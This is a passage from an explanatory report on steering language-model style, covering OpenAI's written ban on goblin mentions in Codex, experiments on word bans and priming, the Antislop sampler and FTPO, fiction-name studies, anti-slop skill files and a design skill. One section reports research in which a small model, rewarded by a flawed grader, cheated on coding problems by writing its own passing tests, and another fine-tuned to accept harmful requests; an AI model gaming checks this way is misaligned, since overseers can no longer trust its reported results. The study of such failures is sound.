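The system prompt is the hardest to rate. It produced the right style 99% of the time in Xu and Sheng's tests, ahead of fine-tuning, but no more than 46% of the time in Marquardt and Brule's. The two studies used different models and different targets. A model can readily follow an instruction to answer in French, and a judge can easily tell whether it has. A reading-ease score depends on hundreds of small choices about word length, and a model that has learned to write like an encyclopedia gets most of them wrong. A developer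 can find out which kind of target they have by running the prompt on a few dozen varied questions before paying for anything else.

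## Forbidding a word: OpenAI's instruction against goblins

Banning a word seems to be the easiest style instruction to write, because nobody has to define a tone and a script can count the failures. In April 2026, people noticed that the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, twice told the new GPT-5.5 model not to talk about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company came to need the rule.

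### From one personality to every conversation

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company reviewed its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the review. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming at the time.

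GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later. This time, staff traced much of it to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without that personality:

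(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt the personality, and had unknowingly rewarded them for mentioning goblins. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a task, an automatic reward scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for sounding Nerdy tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

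That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which might work like this for a model that calls a software bug a "little goblin":

1. The reward favours playful answers under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of those answers contain "little goblin", so training makes the phrase more likely along with the playfulness.
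3. The phrase turns up more often in the model's later practice answers.
4. Some practice answers become examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the phrase more likely again.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

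A habit can also spread more directly, because the model uses the same weights whatever the system prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The softmax formula could explain this. Adding d to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about e^d, whatever that probability was. If training adds 1 to the score of "goblin" everywhere, a 1% chance under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 2.7%, and a 0.01% chance without it becomes about 0.027%. Both rise by about 170%, but few users would notice the second change.

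Something else in training could have increased both rates, so the parallel rise doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit. A better test would be to train the same model with and without that reward. OpenAI has published no such comparison, but academic researchers have run a related experiment.

### A goblin experiment on small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins. They gathered 10,000 varied requests and had Qwen3-4B answer them under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, plus an instruction to always include a goblin. One answer, to a question about the time in Perth, refers to "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They kept only the answers that included one, then trained separate copies of the models on them, each with a different system prompt. They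 tested every copy under its training prompt and under others.

One comparison looked at whether a model's earlier training mattered. The figures are averages over three training prompts that set a persona.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

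Training the model only under a persona hardly affected its answers under other prompts. But when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop well, because once goblin answers had entered the general fine-tuning data, further training on the Nerdy personality could have strengthened the habit everywhere.

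Zhao and colleagues explain the results by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training that changes this default would then have widespread effects, while the effects of training under a very different persona would tend to stay local. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, habits spread more when the training prompt produced activations close to the default. The average correlation between distance from the default activations and how local the habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

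The experiment differs importantly from OpenAI's training because its models learned from examples that all contained goblins, while OpenAI used a reward that slightly favoured them. Ordinary answers almost never mention goblins, so even 0.4% could be a large relative increase, like the one OpenAI reported. The small-model result makes the loop through fine-tuning data more plausible, but it doesn't rule out direct spread.

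### Why OpenAI used a written ban

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added a rule against them to Codex's instructions. A rule in the prompt takes effect on the next request, without waiting for a later model to be trained.

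The rule, a single sentence that Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, tells Codex not to mention six creatures (trolls, ogres, goblins, gremlins, pigeons and raccoons) or any other animal or creature unless the user's request makes it "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows that the same sentence appears twice, first after a line about matching the agent's personality and then after a ban on platitudes. According to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'*, the full instructions are 3,500 words long, so the two copies make up less than 2% of them.

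The exception for relevant creatures is a good reason to put the rule in a prompt, because code that blocks words would also block them for a programmer working on a fantasy game with goblins. The model can judge whether a creature is relevant, though not always correctly.

A prompt has no effect in products that don't include it. Gizmodo reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched the logs of agents that ran GPT-5.5 in another program, OpenClaw. At least one had used "goblin" several times in a day, roughly where a person might say "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that this behaviour was one of the reasons for the rule. Codex users could also remove the rule with a command, published by OpenAI, that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions.

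A repair in training would go wherever the model goes. Zhao and colleagues tested one that lets a developer keep a playful persona while limiting its influence. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for changing the answers that the model gives with no system prompt:

total loss = error on the goblin examples + difference from the original model's default answers

For Qwen3-4B trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Llama showed the same pattern, with mentions under other prompts falling from 50.5% to 6.1%. But a developer has to add the penalty before the habit spreads, so it would not have helped OpenAI with a model that was nearly ready to launch.

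### Looking for evidence that the ban worked

OpenAI published no measurement of how well the ban worked. It reported that GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality, but it didn't compare Codex's output with and without the rule.

The best outside test, in the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, is small. It sent several requests to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. Half of the runs had no system prompt, and the other half had the Codex prompt, including the ban. The table shows totals for all five models.

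| Request | Answers with "goblin", no system prompt | With the Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A creature that starts with G | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Favourite word that starts with g and ends with n | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| What to discuss about fantasy and adventure | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the ban, the number of answers mentioning goblins fell from 18 to 4, but GPT-5.2 produced 13 of the 18. GPT-5.5, the model the ban was meant for, mentioned no goblins with or without it. On the request for a creature, GPT-5.4 went from no goblins to three, a difference small enough to be chance. That request also told the models to ignore their system prompt.

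The rest of the Codex prompt could also explain the changes. GPT-5.5 gave "garden" as its favourite word nine times out of ten without the prompt, but "gumption" seven times out of ten with it, and the ban covers neither word. When the author asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. Isolating the ban's effect would require removing only those two sentences and leaving the other 3,450 or so words in place.

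The author concluded that the lack of goblins was evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI's explanation soon showed that training was the cause. This mistake is easy to make with rare habits, because a small sample often misses them. If 1% of answers contain a goblin and a ban halves that rate, a tester would need about 4,700 answers with the ban and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A blogger testing for an hour can't collect that many answers, though OpenAI has enough traffic to do so.

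Arena, a site where people compare models, has much more traffic. The blog post quotes Arena's statement that GPT models' use of creature words had shown up on the site, where no ban applied. This confirms the habit, but it doesn't show how well the ban worked, because there is no matching set of answers written under the ban.

Counting the answers that contain the word isn't quite enough either, because some of them need it. Wu, Li and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of answers that contain a phrase and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026). Suppose 100 of 10,000 Codex answers mention goblins, and 20 of those are about games that feature them. A perfect rule would leave the mentions in those 20. A rule that left them in only five would look even better by a simple count, although it would have removed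 relevant mentions from 15 answers.

OpenAI also overcorrected in this way when it instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often, as the company admits in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026). Some users found that ChatGPT no longer used their names at all unless they asked. OpenAI began rolling out a fix in December 2026.

### Telling a model not to answer "Paris"

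Controlled experiments give a better idea of when bans fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer. The prompts included facts ("The capital of France is"), idioms ("Spill the") and surreal sentences with a missing word. Rana kept a prompt only if a separate model gave the intended answer without having seen it.

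Each request asked for exactly one English word and banned the obvious one. The model answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers. Rana also measured the probability of the banned word when the ban was absent, and called it *semantic pressure*. Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the first version of the paper, and these are the corrected results.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
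|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A curve fitted to the answers gives the chance of breaking the ban, where p is the word's probability without it:

chance of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76p))

This comes to about 5% when p is near zero, 17% when p is 0.5 and 45% when p is 1. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

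To study the causes, Rana looked at the answer the model gives when the software always picks the likeliest next token. By this measure, the ban held on 1,876 of the 2,500 prompts. It held on 942 of the 1,004 prompts with the lowest pressure, but on only 465 of the 903 with the highest. The 624 failures fall into three groups:

- In 39.9%, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the model still chose it.
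- In 32.9%, the ban lowered the probability by 10 points or less.
- In 27.2%, the ban raised the probability.

The last group supports the popular idea that naming a word can make a model use it, an effect known as priming. The ban also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of the cases where the model obeyed it. Altogether, the ban backfired to some degree on about one prompt in six.

In the larger group of failures, the ban reduced the obvious word's probability, but not by enough. To study these failures, Rana estimated what the model would answer if it stopped after each of its 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. The obvious word had almost no probability until the last six layers. For high-pressure prompts where the ban worked, the word's estimated probability after the last layer was 22%, compared with 93% without the ban. Where the ban failed, it was 86%, compared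 with 94% without the ban.

Each layer has an attention part, which draws information from earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which processes that information. In the final layer, the feed-forward part added 12.4 to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Together, these differences make the word's score about 3.2 higher in failures, enough to multiply its odds by about 24 if the other scores stay the same.

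Rana then tested whether the late layers carried the effect of the ban by replacing their activations with ones from a run without the ban. This raised the word's probability by up to 38 percentage points where the ban had worked, but lowered it by up to 15 points where the ban had failed. In the failed cases, then, the ban had been making the word more likely.

The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The common explanation, that the model pays attention to "Paris" and not to "do not", therefore can't explain why some bans fail.

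The results suggest that bans help most with likely words, even though they also fail most often with those words. On the high-pressure prompts, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes and 19 in failures, or about 56 overall. On the low-pressure prompts, it lowered the probability by 2 points in successes but raised it by 41 in the few failures, so the overall average barely changed. "Goblin" is an unlikely word in most sentences about code, so naming it in the instruction may not have helped.

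Rana's task is much harder than following a typical style rule, though. A model that can't say "Paris" has no correct one-word answer left, while a bug in a program can always be called a "fault" or a "glitch". The 44% failure rate therefore probably overestimates how often a ban on stock phrases would fail. The colon ban in the plastic-bottle experiment, where the models could write a sentence instead, worked almost every time. The Qwen model is also small and old compared with GPT-5.5.

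### When other text follows the ban

People who try not to think of a white bear often keep thinking of it, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for something similar in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts contained a topic and a banned word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In one prompt, the topic was farm animals, the banned word was "sheep", and the text that followed was a sentence about cows and pigs.

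The researchers measured how likely the banned word was to come next, compared with its average probability after the longest added texts:

rebound = log₂(probability now) − average log₂(probability after the longest texts)

A rebound of 3 means the word is eight times as likely. Mann and colleagues report that rebound appeared immediately after the ban. Rebound tended to be strongest when the added text was about the same topic and weakest when that text repeated what came before. For Llama 3 8B, total rebound across all lengths was 2.83 with related text and 0.31 with repetition. The pattern did not hold for Qwen3 14B, where the totals were almost equal, at 2.33 with related text and 2.35 with repetition.

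The researchers also write that rebound grows with longer distractions, but their measure can't show this well. It compares every result with those for the longest texts, so the average rebound there is zero by definition. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text type, rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the length range. A simpler explanation is that mentioning a word makes it more likely to appear soon afterwards, and that this effect fades. To show that the ban itself causes rebound, the experiment would need a comparison prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them.

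The study also doesn't give failure rates, because it measured probabilities and not finished text. A word can become eight times as likely and still almost never appear. Several of the models, including GPT-2, were not trained to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that a ban didn't work on them. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues also switched off parts of Llama 3 8B one at a time. About 15 to 20 of its more than 1,000 attention heads, the units that control which earlier text the model uses, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that amplified the rebound most were in the middle layers, while Rana found the important differences near the end of another model. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so there is no agreed location in a model where bans fail.

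### Bans on trained habits

Unlike "Paris", which is likely because it is the right answer, "goblin" was likely because OpenAI had trained its models to use it. Zhao and colleagues ran two further experiments that tested written rules against trained habits, though these were more serious than a stock phrase.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt that told it to refuse such requests cut acceptance to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

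In the other experiment, a written rule failed to stop the model from cheating. The researchers trained the same model with rewards on coding problems, using a grader that gave full marks to a wrong solution if the model defined its own test and made it pass automatically. After training, the model cheated this way on 41.8% of problems with no system prompt and on 53.6% with a prompt that said "Do not resort to reward hacking". The difference is within the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that the ban made cheating worse. When the researchers used a version of their penalty during training, cheating fell to zero with or without the prompt.

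These results support OpenAI's decision to remove the goblin reward rather than rely on the ban permanently. They don't show how often the ban fails. A strong model can probably stop using a decorative word more easily than a small model can stop using a strategy that earned it the maximum score.

### How to word a ban

Rana recommends avoiding the forbidden word where possible. The instruction can name a category, as in "Do not mention any cities", or say what the model should do instead, as in "Use only general geographic terms". Mann and colleagues similarly suggest telling a model to focus on one thing instead of forbidding another. Neither study tested these alternatives, so the advice is only a reasonable inference from the priming results.

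OpenAI's rule names six creatures and then adds a category, "other animals or creatures", which also covers badgers and gnomes. Naming the six still risks priming the model to mention them. A positive instruction might tell Codex to describe bugs in plain technical language. This would give the model an alternative to "goblin" without using the word, but it would be less precise and could also remove jokes that users enjoy.

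Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned phrases can change the wording of an answer without changing the judgement behind it. A model that can't write "Great question!" may praise a poor question in some other way, so a better rule would be to assess the question honestly.

Rana expects better wording to help when naming the word made it more likely, but not when the model was already very likely to use it. Even if better wording had prevented every failure of the first kind, the overall failure rate in the one-word experiment would have dropped only from 25% to 18%. For words that a model is very likely to use, Rana advises filtering the finished text as well.

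## Removing stock phrases from fiction

OpenAI's rule named six creatures, but a novelist who wants a model to avoid its stock phrases needs a far longer list, which can run to thousands of entries. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that finds a model's overused phrases. It also introduces two ways to remove them, a decoding-time control and a form of fine-tuning.

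### Measuring overuse

The measure of overuse is a ratio:

overuse of a phrase = its frequency in the model's text / its frequency in human text

Each model wrote 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit. The human frequencies for phrases came from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, and those for single words from a general word-frequency database. The researchers ignored very common words when counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" covers "her heart hammered against her ribs". These are some of the highest ratios for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

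| Word or phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

A high ratio doesn't always mean a reader will see the phrase often. If people wrote "heart hammered ribs" once in 10 million words, a ratio of 1,192 would mean the model wrote it once in about 8,400 words, or ten times in a novel. The ratios for single words are probably inflated, because words like "stammered" are more common in anyone's fiction than in general writing.

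Each family of models has its own favourites, so a list made for Gemma won't fit Llama well.

### Going back to the start of the phrase

Blocking tokens is a crude way to ban a phrase. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first token also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler avoids this by acting only once the whole phrase has appeared:

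1. The software searches the text for banned phrases as the model writes.
2. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It lowers that token's probability by a factor that depends on a strength setting, s.
4. It removes the unlikely candidates and draws again.

The formula for the third step is:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

A strength of 0 changes nothing, and a strength of 1 divides the probability by ten billion, which is effectively a ban. The fourth step uses a filter called min-p, which keeps only words whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top candidate's.

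Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, but a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", giving "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", below the filter's 10% minimum, so "Tapestry" is the only word left. The software then leaves that occurrence alone, which prevents an endless loop.

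At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be five times as likely. Even so, Paech and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in their tests. It removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but still let the model use one when the prompt explicitly asked for it.

The list can also include patterns with gaps, such as "It's not X, it's Y". When given that pattern, the sampler removed every instance of it from a small Qwen model's output.

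Going back so often cut the model's output speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long. The researchers call these worst cases, since few people would need lists this long.

### Training the phrases out

The second method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed afterwards. The training data comes from the sampler, which records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and the reasonable alternatives each time it goes back. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

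Training raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token until each leads by a margin, m. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

preference loss = Σ w(c) × ln(1 + e^(m − lead(c))) / Σ w(c)

Here lead(c) is the score of alternative c minus the score of the rejected token. The weight w(c) is (m − lead(c)) / m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the default margin of 2, three invented leads over "Elara" give:

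| Alternative | Lead over "Elara" | Weight | ln(1 + e^(2 − lead)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | −2 | 1 | 4.02 |
| Isolde | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Freya | 2.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The loss is (4.02 + 0.5 × 1.31) / 1.5, or about 3.1. Most of it comes from "Nadia", which is still behind "Elara". "Freya" already leads by more than the margin, so its weight is zero and training stops pushing it up.

Two further terms in the loss limit the damage. One penalises any change to the scores of unrelated words. The other penalises changes to the scores of "Elara" and its alternatives only beyond a certain size. When the researchers effectively turned off the margin's stopping rule, a writing-quality score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100.

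### The comparison on Gemma

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models with each method on the same data, then had the models write 1,000 pieces from new prompts.

| Method and length of list | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long-story quality | Variety of vocabulary |
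|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler removed all the banned phrases and scored slightly above the original model on writing quality. Simple token banning ruined the text, lowering its quality score to 28 when the list had 8,000 phrases. FTPO did little harm overall, though its long-story score dropped by almost four points with the shortest list. It also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of the phrases. The researchers trained only that model's output layer because the model was so easily damaged.

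GPT-5 scored writing quality and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories, so no human reader confirmed these results. The GPT-5 scoring guide focuses on formatting, coherence and repetition. It is good at detecting broken text, but an unchanged score of 68 doesn't show that readers would enjoy the cleaned stories more.

### Written bans, tested on names

Paech and colleagues write that telling a model to avoid a list of words has "limited efficacy" and may backfire, but they did not test such an instruction in their comparison. *Antislop* is therefore good evidence that the sampler and FTPO work, but not that they work better than an instruction.

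The closest test of written bans in fiction covers character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, mostly small or medium-sized. Its main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 13%.

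| Method | Share of characters with the top name | Chance of a shared name | English names found in US records | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20.9% | 7.3% | 52% | 1× |
| "Avoid clichéd names" | 22.8% | About 8% | 46% | – |
| Written ban on 20 names | 7.9% | 1.6% | 20% | 1.3× |
| Reviewer that requests rewrites | 5.0% | 1.0% | 38% | 2.8× |
| Code that chooses the names | 2.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 3.3× |

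The general instruction didn't help. Names became more repetitive in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was small enough to be due to chance.

Listing each model's 20 most-used names worked much better, but the models began repeating new ones. Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times in about 200 stories. The new names were also stranger, which is why so few appear in US birth records. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before it was given the list, but then it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

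The reviewer looked up each name in a running count and asked for a rewrite if a name had appeared too often. In the last method, the model wrote the story with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names and gave each set a probability. A program chose the most probable set in which every name was still rare in that model's stories. This method cut the chance of a shared name by 95%. Replacing the rarity check with a random draw from the five sets, weighted by the model's stated probabilities, still cut it by 89%. When the model filled in the placeholders without proposing several sets, the improvement was nearly two-thirds of the full method's. In a small blind test, three readers showed no clear preference between the resulting stories and the originals.

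The experiment also allows a rough comparison of a written ban with FTPO, because one of the 20 models was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Its chance of a shared name was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary Gemma and 3.0% for ordinary Gemma with the written ban. The ban had an advantage because its list came from names Gemma had used in the same task. FTPO had pushed "Elara" out of the model's top three names, but "Tiber" still appeared 47 times.

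Names are easy to remove because a program can replace one without changing the rest of the sentence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues expect a ban on "shimmer" to produce more "glimmer", but have not tested this. They did count how often stories opened with the same few words. The general instruction against clichés mostly left this repetition unchanged or made it worse, while the FTPO model had half as much in English.

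A short written list of forbidden words can work almost as well as blocking them in code. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two open models played the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a target word in up to 30 words without using a few forbidden ones. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of 194 cards with a written ban, and on 98.5% and 96.4% with two kinds of blocking in code.

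For gpt-oss-20b, the written ban worked on 97.4% of cards when the model reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't. Blocking scored lower than the written ban when the model reasoned, at 92.3% and 87.1%, but almost all of its failures were clues that gave away the answer itself, which the code did not block.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a specific written ban is worth trying for a short list of phrases, if someone checks what replaces them. Neither experiment included a list of thousands of phrases, where the sampler and FTPO would probably have a much larger advantage.

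### Skill files and checking scripts

The Antislop sampler needs the model's next-word probabilities and FTPO needs its weights, so people who use hosted models mostly rely on skill files and scripts.

The *no-ai-slop skill*, a popular skill file by the newsletter writer Peter Yang, had nearly 8,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by September 2026. It bans 26 words and phrases, including "delve", "robust" and "tapestry", and describes 18 patterns to cut, most of them with examples. One pattern is the "colon reveal", as in "The best part: it learns."

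The skill edits an existing draft. The agent reads the draft, notes which traits of the writer's voice to keep, makes the smallest changes that fix the problems, and checks the result against a separate list. If any check fails, it revises and checks again. A user can also ask it to point out the patterns without rewriting anything.

This should work better than a ban given before writing, because the agent can compare each rule with sentences that already exist. But the same model edits and checks the text, so it may miss its own habits. The file is also meant for emails, posts and business documents. It doesn't include stock fiction choices such as the name Elara or hammering hearts, so a novelist would have to add a list of them.

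Yang's *Use My /No-AI-Slop Skill to Remove 20+ Patterns of AI Slop* gives examples of the skill in use but no measurements. The skill is also only part of the process for Yang, who spends the first quarter writing or dictating a rough draft without AI and the last quarter editing line by line by hand.

*Humanizer*, a similar skill by Siqi Chen, draws on Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing and comes preinstalled in an agent called Hermes.

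Scripts make the checking more consistent. *slop-guard* scores a text from 0 to 100 using 23 rules and more than 200 patterns, without using a model. It returns each offending phrase with advice on how to fix it, which the agent can use to revise. Its developer wanted a check fast enough to run on every draft (*Slop Guard*, 2026).

slop-guard runs only when the agent calls it. *unslopify* avoids that weakness by running automatically after every response in Claude Code. If a response fails, the script sends it back once for a rewrite, with a list of the problems. It also stores the responses that pass and flags any eight-word phrase the agent reuses in a later one. This could catch a newly overused name such as "Hemlock" only if the words around it were repeated too, so a fiction writer would also want a running count of names and short phrases.

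Strict rules can create a recognisable style of their own. Earlier versions of *noslop*, a small project that combines a skill with a checking script, gave every draft the same clipped, number-filled structure, according to its developer. The current version tells the agent to look for overcorrection as well as clichés.

### Recognising AI fiction without the phrases

Removing stock phrases doesn't change a story's plot, characters or order of events. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) tested whether these features alone reveal that a model wrote the story.

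A model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging nearly 5,000 words.

GPT-5.1 summarised and compared a sample of 600 other stories to find how the human and AI versions differed. The researchers turned these differences into 304 questions with fixed answer options, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story, and a classifier learned to identify the AI stories from the answers.

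Without the 47 questions related to style, the classifier scored 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. With them, it scored 96.0%. The differences in storytelling were large:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
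| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The researchers also had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and needless explanation. The classifier scored 95.5% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. This small drop is unsurprising, because the edits changed short stretches of text and the classifier used features of the whole story. The result confirms that editing can clean up a story's sentences while leaving the storytelling almost unchanged.

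The habit of showing emotion through the body may also explain why some stock phrases are hard to remove. A model that can't write "her heart hammered against her ribs" still tends strongly to describe fear physically, so it may write about a tightening chest instead. An instruction to name the emotion plainly, or to leave it out, would address the habit behind both phrases.

A recognisable trait isn't necessarily a flaw. Many good stories have no subplots and run in chronological order, though most editors would cut a narrator's explanation of the moral. The scores also depend on a model's answers about each story, which agreed well with people's on a sample of 240. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cautions that StoryScope's questions about perspective don't fully capture who is telling a story and whose viewpoint it follows.

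*StoryScope* describes what models do by default, because its prompts gave a premise and no advice on structure. Russell and colleagues did not test whether a model would write differently if told to add a subplot or leave the theme unstated. Fine-tuning on one author's books made passages much harder to detect as AI-written, but those passages were too short to have much plot.

A fixed instruction to add a flashback could easily put one in every story, making it a new stock device. *noslop* tries to avoid this in long fiction by offering a menu of structural choices, from which the agent picks at most three and often none. The agent may keep picking the same ones, so it would be safer to have a script draw them at random for each story.

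## Making web pages look less generic

Models also make stock choices in web design. When someone asks for a landing page, the page that introduces a product, without further guidance, the model tends to use Inter, a plain typeface, and purple gradients on a white background. In November 2025, Anthropic published a skill for designing a website's front end, the part people see, to correct this tendency.

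### A design brief in 400 tokens

The skill is based on Anthropic's idea of distributional convergence, a model's tendency to produce designs like the safest ones in its training data. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it.

The main text is about 400 tokens long. It starts by telling the model that it tends towards generic pages, which users call "AI slop", and then covers four subjects:

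- **Typography:** choose distinctive fonts and avoid common ones such as Arial and Inter.
- **Colour:** commit to one scheme, with dominant colours and sharp accents.
- **Motion:** plan one good animation as the page loads, rather than scattering small effects.
- **Backgrounds:** use layered gradients or patterns instead of solid colours.

The instructions then list clichés to avoid and include a request to vary the fonts, the overall style and the choice of light or dark themes. Anthropic recommends this middle level of detail, since exact colour codes would be too rigid and a request for a beautiful page would be too vague.

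The company also tried a shorter prompt that covered only fonts, telling the model to pair very thin letters with very heavy ones and to make headings at least three times the size of smaller text. Other parts of the design also seemed to improve.

The evidence for the full prompt is three pairs of pictures, showing a landing page, a blog and an admin dashboard, each with and without the skill. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), an earlier Anthropic guide with the same prompt, also relied on three pairs. Neither source gives scores, names judges or explains how many pages the model made before someone chose these. Anthropic was describing its own product, so it had a reason to choose flattering examples.

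It would be hard to show that a page is less generic even with well-chosen pairs, because a page is generic when it looks like many others. A fair test needs dozens of pages made with the skill, not just one. Other researchers have since scored published design skills in controlled tests.

### From Inter to Space Grotesk

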